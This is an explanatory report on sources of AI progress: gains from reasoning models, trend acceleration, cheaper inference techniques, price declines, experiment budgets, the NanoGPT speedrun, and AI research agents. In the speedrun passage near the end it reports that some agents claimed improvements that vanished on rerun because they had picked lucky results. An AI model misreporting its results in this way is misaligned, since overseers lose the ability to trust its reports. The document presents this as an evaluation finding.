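A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in 2024. To measure the gain from this innovation, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. Their estimate, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), uses a curve fitted to the test scores of OpenAI's older models at different levels of pretraining compute.

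On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original models.

Part of this gain comes from using more compute on each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. They found that the two contributed about equally, which would make each worth roughly a factor of 3. But extended thinking also made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. The tenfold figure therefore measures a reduction in training compute that is partly offset by greater compute use at inference.

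The estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies knows for certain which older model each reasoning model came from, and there were few models to fit the curves to. Reasoning models improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The gains were small or absent in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken, and about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement.

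Ho and Berg suggest that the gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is hard to reconcile with the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the Transformer at 2023 scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues compared loss on text, while Ho and Berg compared test scores.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's recent data on its own models allow a more direct comparison. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the loss of its models after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. However, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single capability score.

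Before 2024, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year, so a 22-point gap equals more than two and a half years of progress at that pace. Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. The rest could come from other parts of post-training. o3's score also reflects the long reasoning it writes before each answer. Epoch AI occasionally recalculates the index, and in an earlier version the gap was about 18 points.

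GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. He is probably right about the models' abilities, but pretraining methods may still have improved, because a developer can use a better method to reach the same loss with less compute. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The slow period for pretraining loss ended in early 2026, and OpenAI's loss has since fallen about seven times faster, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

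### The speed-up of 2024

If reinforcement learning made such a difference, capabilities should have started improving faster when developers adopted it. Epoch AI tested this using the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on release. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and the rate of improvement rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of almost 90%.

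The size and date of the bend are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, slightly after that interval ends. Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well as two lines.

A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The three measures were the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the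 time, measured by how long the tasks take people.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and it showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The result is consistent with the idea that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, but it also suggests that progress has sped up less outside mathematics and programming. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, adds that the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement flaw. Researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

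### Progress at a fixed perplexity

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Vladimir Ivanov measured how much models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Open models suit this test because anyone can download the pretrained version and measure its log-perplexity, which is another name for loss.

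Ivanov measured it on web text, code and other material, all published after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenisers. He then fitted a formula of the form

ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity before post-training) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, which is the improvement per year between models with equally good pretraining, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, and the choice of text made little difference.

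Over the same period, the best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast as progress overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. This result suggests that progress would slow by about half if developers agreed to stop lowering their pretraining loss, as some have proposed for safety reasons.

The 52% includes the effect of reinforcement learning and of anything else that raised scores without lowering perplexity, such as longer thinking or post-training on the outputs of stronger models. It leaves out the initial jump from reasoning training, because all 19 models had already made it.

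Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers of open models can learn from the outputs of better closed ones, while the leading developers have no stronger model to copy. If perplexity reached a limit and models could improve only through post-training and longer thinking, developers would put more effort into those methods than they did in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's history shows how much the share can vary, since its pretraining loss hardly changed for almost three years while its scores rose quickly.

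### One speed-up per company?

Anthropic's progress seems to have roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. METR thinks most of this acceleration is probably due to AI systems that help with research, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed a simpler explanation.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's alone. OpenAI pulled ahead of everyone else, so its trend became the trend for the best models. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate at that time, but it sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company has therefore had a single speed-up of about twofold. In 2024, AI agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's, and people usually credit it to reinforcement learning on reasoning. Anthropic's could be the same thing a year later.

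The scores in Epoch AI's table support the first half of this argument.

| Developer | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 15.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 13.5 |

These rates use only the first and last model of each period, and the early scores are very uncertain. Still, OpenAI clearly sped up after GPT-4o, while Anthropic's pace changed little before late 2025.

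The timing of Anthropic's reasoning models is a problem for the second half of nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Ho and Berg found that it gained about as much from reasoning as OpenAI's models did. If the same cause was at work, Anthropic's trend should have bent then. The explanation works only if Anthropic did not do this training on a large scale until late 2025. Anthropic has not published the figures for its reinforcement learning compute that would settle the point.

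Model size is another possible explanation. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger class than its earlier Opus models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and found that the data fit a jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay expects that the steeper trend comes partly from Anthropic's own use of Mythos.

Future scores could also help distinguish between the explanations. If reinforcement learning caused a single speed-up at each company, progress should continue at the new pace, or slow down as the cheap increases in compute run out. If AI systems are speeding up research, progress should keep accelerating as those systems improve. OpenAI already had one speed-up in 2024, so a second would also count against nostalgebraist's explanation, unless the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss could account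 for it.

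## Cheaper inference

Rollouts, long chains of reasoning and answers to customers all come from inference, so cheaper inference saves developers money in both training and everyday use. The price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, but better algorithms account for only part of the decline.

### Reading and writing

A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, as in pretraining. For each token, every attention layer calculates a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it passes to them. The chips store both in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

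In the second phase, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, as it does in a rollout. In each pass, the chips read the parameters and the cache from memory, do fairly little arithmetic, and add the new token's keys and values to the cache.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the timing for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In its example, the model runs on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, which together can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, and 100 users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get an answer of 1,000. At peak speed, reading all the prompts takes about 100 milliseconds, nearly all of it arithmetic. Writing the answers takes at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the chips must also read 500 gigabytes of parameters 1,000 times, along with the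 users' caches, which takes about 920 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for roughly 95% of the writing phase.

Faster memory can speed up text generation even if the arithmetic is no faster. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads 4.8 terabytes per second from memory instead of 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. For one user of an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit, this raises the maximum speed from about 210 tokens per second to 300.

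### Batching

Once the chips have read a parameter from memory, they can use it for many users at little extra cost. Operators therefore process requests in batches. They can also use the idle arithmetic units to read the next batch's prompts while the current batch is writing. In Epoch AI's example, the time in milliseconds for B users to get 1,000 tokens each is the larger of

869 + 0.5B (memory traffic) and 1.5B (arithmetic)

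| Users at once | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 300 | 1.02 s | 294,000 | 980 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |

Going from 100 users to 869 raises the rack's output sixfold but slows each user down by less than a third. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so adding users makes everyone wait longer without raising output.

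Real racks are much slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The delay is about the same no matter how many users share it, which makes large batches even more worthwhile.

### Smaller caches

Users can share the parameters, but each needs a separate cache. K2.6's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt. A 128,000-token prompt takes 4.5 gigabytes, so the caches of about 110 users with prompts that long hold as much data as all the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with a model like K2.6 if prompts were 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million if they were 128,000 tokens long. Agents that work on large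 code bases often need the longer prompts.

K2.6's cache would be far larger with the original design of attention. In that design, each layer has many heads that capture different relationships in the text, and every head stores its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. The largest Llama 3 model has 128 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is 16 times smaller than if every head had its own set. At 16-bit precision, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 4 gigabytes instead of 66.

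K2.6 uses latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced. In each layer, the model compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. Stored in 16-bit, its cache for the same prompt would take 0.56 gigabytes, about a seventh of Llama's. This method requires more arithmetic, because each head has to work with the compressed list, which is longer than an ordinary key. Epoch AI estimates that attention arithmetic increases three- to fourfold while the model generates text, when the arithmetic units would otherwise be partly idle.

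Sparse attention keeps the full cache but reads less of it. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, uses a small index to score all earlier tokens, then reads the stored keys and values of only the 2,048 most relevant. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the cache. The model still has to scan the index, so the overall saving is smaller. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the method.

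Operators can also keep a cache after an answer is complete, so that an agent that calls a tool and then continues does not have to reread its entire history at each step. These caches soon fill the chips' main memory, and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, describes how operators move them to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives.

### Fewer bits, and several tokens at a time

Shorter number formats save more when a model generates text than when it trains, because they directly cut memory traffic. K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit and would take up 2 terabytes in 16-bit. With 300 users, each pass at peak memory speed would take 1.0 milliseconds in 4-bit and 3.6 in 16-bit. The gain in practice is smaller. Moonshot reported that 4-bit parameters roughly doubled the speed of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

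In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. It accepts them up to the first mistake and supplies the right token at that point, so the answer is as good as if the main model had written every token itself. If each guess is right with probability p and the draft has k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

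(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

With three guesses that are each right 80% of the time, the model produces an average of 2.95 tokens per pass. DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in module that guesses one extra token. DeepSeek found that 85–90% of these guesses were right and that the model generated text 1.8 times as fast, close to what the formula predicts.

Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations of speculative decoding triple the speed of writing for a given batch. They don't speed up the reading phase, so total output rises 1.6- to 2-fold. The gain disappears once a batch is so large that arithmetic is the bottleneck, because the main model has to do arithmetic even for the guesses it rejects.

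Another approach is to use separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers. When both phases share chips, a long prompt can delay other users' answers that are already in progress. Separate machines let operators choose the hardware and batch size that suit each phase, but every cache must then be sent across the network. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that their version, Splitwise, gave up to 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) includes such set-ups in its benchmark of AI chips.

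The gains from batching, 4-bit parameters and speculative decoding overlap, so they can't be multiplied together. Each reduces the time spent reading parameters for each token, so using one leaves less time for the others to save.

### Training longer to run cheaper

A developer can also overtrain, which means making the model smaller and training it on more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. DeepMind's formula for the loss gives a rough estimate of how much extra training this takes. The models below all have the same predicted loss as the example from earlier sections, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens.

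| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0e24 | 2e11 |
| 50 billion | 23 trillion | 6.9e24 | 1e11 |
| 25 billion | 99 trillion | 1.5e25 | 5e10 |

The 50-billion-parameter model takes about 9e23 FLOP more to train and saves 1e11 FLOP on every token it processes afterwards. It breaks even after

9e23 / 1e11 = 9 trillion tokens

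Halving the model again requires much more extra training compute. It takes another 7.9e24 FLOP and saves only 5e10 FLOP per token, so the savings offset the extra training after about another 160 trillion tokens.

Popular models reach these token counts quickly. Google has said that its platforms process 1.2 billion tokens per second, which probably includes prompts as well as answers. At that rate, 9 trillion tokens take about two hours and 160 trillion about a day and a half. Google spreads this traffic over many models, but a model with even a few per cent of it would process enough tokens to justify the smaller size within weeks or months. Tokens generated in reinforcement learning rollouts also count towards the total.

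A lack of text is more likely to stop a developer than the cost of computing. The 25-billion-parameter model needs 99 trillion tokens, about 26 times as many as DCLM-Baseline contains. By the same formula, a 10-billion-parameter model would need more than 100,000 trillion tokens. Shrinking models further therefore depends on other methods, such as distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that distillation and overtraining can cut inference compute about tenfold but require 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

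Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that models below a certain size may never be good agents and notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores imply.

### The plunging price of thought

*The plunging price of thought* (2026), by David Roodman of Epoch AI, is the most recent large study of prices. It looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates since 2023. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The study measures the cost of answering a question, so a model with cheap tokens has no advantage if it needs many more of them.

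The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less.

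The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It initially falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and after two years by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye think the first company to reach a level may be able to charge a premium briefly, until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early drop in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than lower costs.

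### What the threefold estimate leaves out

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part that comes from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach also led the study of Transformers and LSTMs, but this one uses prices instead of training runs. The researchers collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then kept the models that offered the best value when they appeared, and fitted

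log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × (performance) + b₂ × (date)

The coefficient b₂ gives how fast the price of a given level of performance changes. Its estimated value corresponds to a 5.3-fold price drop per year on GPQA Diamond and an 11.7-fold drop per year on AIME, a mathematics competition.

To remove the effect of competition, the researchers repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Any company can run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the chips. These prices fell about 4.6-fold on both tests. The researchers then divided this figure by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware.

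| Source of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (the remainder) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, but neither is precise, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. The results also depend on the choice of models. When all open models were included, rather than only those that offered the best value, the hardware-adjusted price on GPQA Diamond rose slightly.

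The threefold figure attributed to algorithms also includes gains from better data and distillation, and the method does not remove the effect of overtraining. If a developer spends more on training to get a smaller model, the price of using the model falls. The figure counts that whole saving, even though the extra spending on training offsets part of it.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Roodman's 13-fold fall includes hardware and profit margins, so the comparable figures are 5.3 and 11.7, not 3. The remaining gap is small given the width of the intervals. Roodman's data also run later and cover more benchmarks, and the average depends on how many of the performance levels are new. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate varied by performance level, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

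An older Epoch AI estimate had inference prices falling 9- to 900-fold a year, but it was based on the price per token and didn't account for the longer answers that reasoning models write. Answers can also get shorter. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, according to Epoch AI, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

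Buyers may not notice such falls. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed the posted prices of 3,208 models across the whole market, not just the cheapest at each level. The price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the quality-adjusted rate by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6, though the ranking of models stayed almost the same.

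All of these studies measure prices, which can differ a lot from costs. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, found that providers' prices for the same model often differed by up to ten times, and estimated that many closed models sold at a large mark-up. Prices may also be below cost. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. The threefold estimate is less exposed to both problems because it relies on open models, which makes it the better guide to technical progress. The 13-fold figure is more useful to a customer deciding whether a task will soon be affordable.

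### What developers do with the savings

Cheaper inference raises capability only if developers spend the savings on more inference, which they do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question.

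In reinforcement learning, cheaper inference allows more rollouts on the same budget. If generating rollouts takes three quarters of the chip time, cutting generation time to a third halves the total, so the same amount of chip time allows twice as many rollouts. The time needed to update the model limits the gain.

Efficiency gains also make longer reasoning affordable. If inference costs fall threefold each year, then after two to three years, answers 10 to 20 times longer, like those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, would cost the same as short answers did at the start. If costs fall 13-fold a year, this would take about a year. This weakens Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning leaves developers with permanently higher running costs. Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are expensive at first, but expects the cost of each to fall quickly.

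Cheap inference also lets companies run more agents, including agents that do AI research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models.

The number of agents also depends on the supply of chips, but peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents those chips can run. Jason Li of Epoch AI therefore built an index that also rates chips on memory and on communication between chips, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). In November 2026, Li combined the index with sales figures and reported the results in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit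 computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so the chips in use became about 1.8 times as good at running agents for each unit of arithmetic.

Li's figure comes from hardware. If algorithms also cut the computation each task needs to a third, the world's chips could do about 14 times as many tasks of a given difficulty as a year before. This figure is rough because the two estimates behind it cover different periods. Demand may be growing about as fast. Epoch AI notes that the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and expects that a shortage of chips would push up the price of the largest models while most users move to smaller ones.

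## Finding improvements: experiments and AI research agents

Every improvement in data, algorithms or software starts as an idea that someone has to test. Most ideas fail, so researchers use small experiments to try to predict what would happen at full scale. AI agents now do part of this work.

### From a small run to a decision

Suppose a researcher thinks a change to the attention layers will lower the loss. The test that needs the least compute is a pair of small runs on the same data, one with the change and one without. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison with ten times the compute, then with a hundred times. Researchers call this series a scaling ladder. At each scale, they convert the difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain. They fit a curve to these gains and extend it to the size of the planned run.

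The trend matters more than any single result. In this made-up example, two ideas give the same gain in the largest test.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from idea A | Gain from idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| 1e20 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| 1e21 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1e25 (extrapolated) | 0.80 | 1.67 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts A's gain by 10% and raises B's by 8%. If those trends continued, B would save 40% of the compute in a run of 1e25 FLOP, while A would waste 20%. A researcher who stopped after the smallest test would have chosen A.

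Extending a curve across four powers of ten in compute is risky, so developers test the ideas that still look good at progressively larger scales. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, a pair of runs on H100s costs about $30 at 1e19 FLOP and about $320,000 at 1e23. Testing a thousand ideas at 1e19 FLOP therefore costs as much as testing one at 1e22.

Small gains are also hard to tell from luck. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a method that saves 10% of the compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5% at the same compute. Two runs of the same method end with slightly different losses because they start from different random parameters. If that variation is typically 0.2%, one pair of runs is weak evidence for a 0.5% gain, so the researcher needs several pairs.

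Curves fitted to small training runs can accurately predict the results of much larger ones when the method stays the same. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Some abilities were harder to predict than the loss.

Before the final run, a developer needs to combine the ideas that passed earlier tests and compare the result with the old recipe, because the combined gain rarely equals the product of the gains measured separately.

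### Tuning small and training large

A fair comparison of two methods needs good settings for both. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The best learning rate for a small model is often too high for a large one, and trying twenty values on the large one would take too much compute.

A method called muP, short for maximal update parametrisation, adjusts the settings so that the best values stay roughly the same as a model gets wider. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In a layer of width n, each output is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a parameter. AdamW moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate η, and for a given input most of these moves push the sum in the same direction. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, one update therefore changes the output by about

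n × η

With a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 0.26 at width 256 and 8.2 at width 8,192. The first is a moderate adjustment, but the second would overwhelm what the layer had learned. In the wider model, muP divides the learning rate for these layers by 32, the ratio of the two widths, so the change is about 0.26 in both models.

The starting values need a different correction. Because they are random, their contributions partly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of n. muP therefore divides the starting values by the square root of the factor by which the width increases. It has separate rules for the output layer and attention scores.

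Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for large models in *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model.

The theory behind muP is about width, but the best learning rate also depends on the number of layers, the batch size and the length of training, so the best settings can still change as a model grows. Some developers instead fit a curve to the best settings. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) reports formulas in which ten times the compute lowers the best learning rate by 25% and roughly doubles the best batch size.

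Poor tuning is only one reason why a method that works at small scale can fail at large scale. Some gains, such as those from strict data filtering, shrink as compute grows. Other problems appear only in long training runs, like the rounding error that disturbed Nemotron 3 Ultra's training. A design that runs quickly on one chip may also need too much communication between chips when the model is split across thousands of them.

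Developers notice these failures because they pay for them, but they may never learn that an idea they rejected would have helped only a large model.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion to serve customers. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute. Together, these estimates give a rough breakdown of the spending.

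| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Serving customers | $2 billion | 29% |
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |

Anthropic divided its 2025 spending similarly, with about 60% for research and training and 40% for customers. If final runs took 10% to 23% of the research and training share, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they used 6% to 14% of all Anthropic's compute.

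Small runs alone can't explain such large budgets. Reinforcement learning experiments need a model that can already solve some of the tasks, and the larger runs in a ladder cost far more than the smaller ones. Developers also train large models that they never release.

Researchers seem to have more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026 for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, but work on other models expanded and offset about 85% of the decline.

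### The NanoGPT speedrun

Companies rarely publish their experiments, but one public competition has kept a complete record of its successful experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. It must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Contributors can change the model and the training procedure but not the data, and they must repeat their runs enough times to show that the result was not luck.

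Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record cut the time by a little over 4%.

Hans Gundlach asked Claude to put each record into a single category, such as architecture or optimiser. Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that changes to the architecture contributed the most. These were mostly modest alterations to a Transformer, such as new connections between layers. The categories are partly subjective, since many records combined several changes.

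Gundlach also estimated how many FLOP each record used. Nearly all the speedup came from doing less arithmetic, and better use of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1. The starting code was already well optimised, which left little to gain from using the chips better. To estimate the gains engineers had made earlier, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2, about $50,000 in 2019, with the $672 that Andrej Karpathy paid to reproduce it in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 10 and less arithmetic a factor of about 3. That leaves a little over 2 for better use of the chips, but the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

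Another researcher used Claude to sort the 77 records by the depth and origin of their ideas. Shallow ideas (such as upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting) and moderate ones (which required some expertise) together made training about 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 |
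| Adapted from existing work with major changes | 3.0 |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6 |

One record made training 30% faster mainly by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing attention code. The tool was sophisticated but simple to use. The figures therefore understate the value of deep ideas, because much of the difficult work was done before anyone brought the result to the speedrun.

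The classification also explains why progress was so fast. Among the first 20 records, only Muon was a new invention, and most of the others applied techniques that researchers had already published. A third of the later records were inventions. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but much of it came from catching up with several years of research. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

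Muon has since spread to much larger models, but other inventions may be useless outside the competition. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the changes are unlikely to work at larger scales. Gundlach points to tricks that suit only one model size, such as a particular adjustment of the learning rate. However, when contributors applied the methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is still tiny by commercial standards, the gains looked similar, though slightly smaller.

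The record also leaves out the ideas that failed. Nobody knows how many there were alongside the 77 successes, so the speedrun is a poor guide to how much research a given gain requires.

### What agents added to the speedrun

Four of the records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent together with a person. The agents came from four companies that build specialised systems for machine-learning research. Hiverge's agent improved how the chips shared the work, Intology's combined several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster Lab's reduced memory traffic. Dualverse AI's agent, Station, changed the learning rate and started training on shorter passages. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

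All four contributions were shallow or moderate, and none introduced a new idea. But recent human records picked at random look much the same, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. It is also unclear from these cases how much the human partners did and how much compute the agents used.

Two prolific contributors later estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour, or roughly $2,500. Researchers then gave six agents the code from March 2026 and let them spend more than $10,000 on improving it. They looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would have achieved as much as the agent. The agent achieves more than people would on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

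The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of just over 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs, because the agents had only picked lucky results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements and then ran out of good ideas.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient set-up would have made the same improvements cheaper, though probably not larger. The price of a 1% improvement is a rough estimate. Models released since the test are stronger, and the test did not include people working with agents, which is how most developers use them.

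### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on the use of agents inside a large developer. Its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October, at customer prices. By August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a member of the research staff. These figures measure use rather than results, and the spending rose partly because researchers switched to more expensive models.

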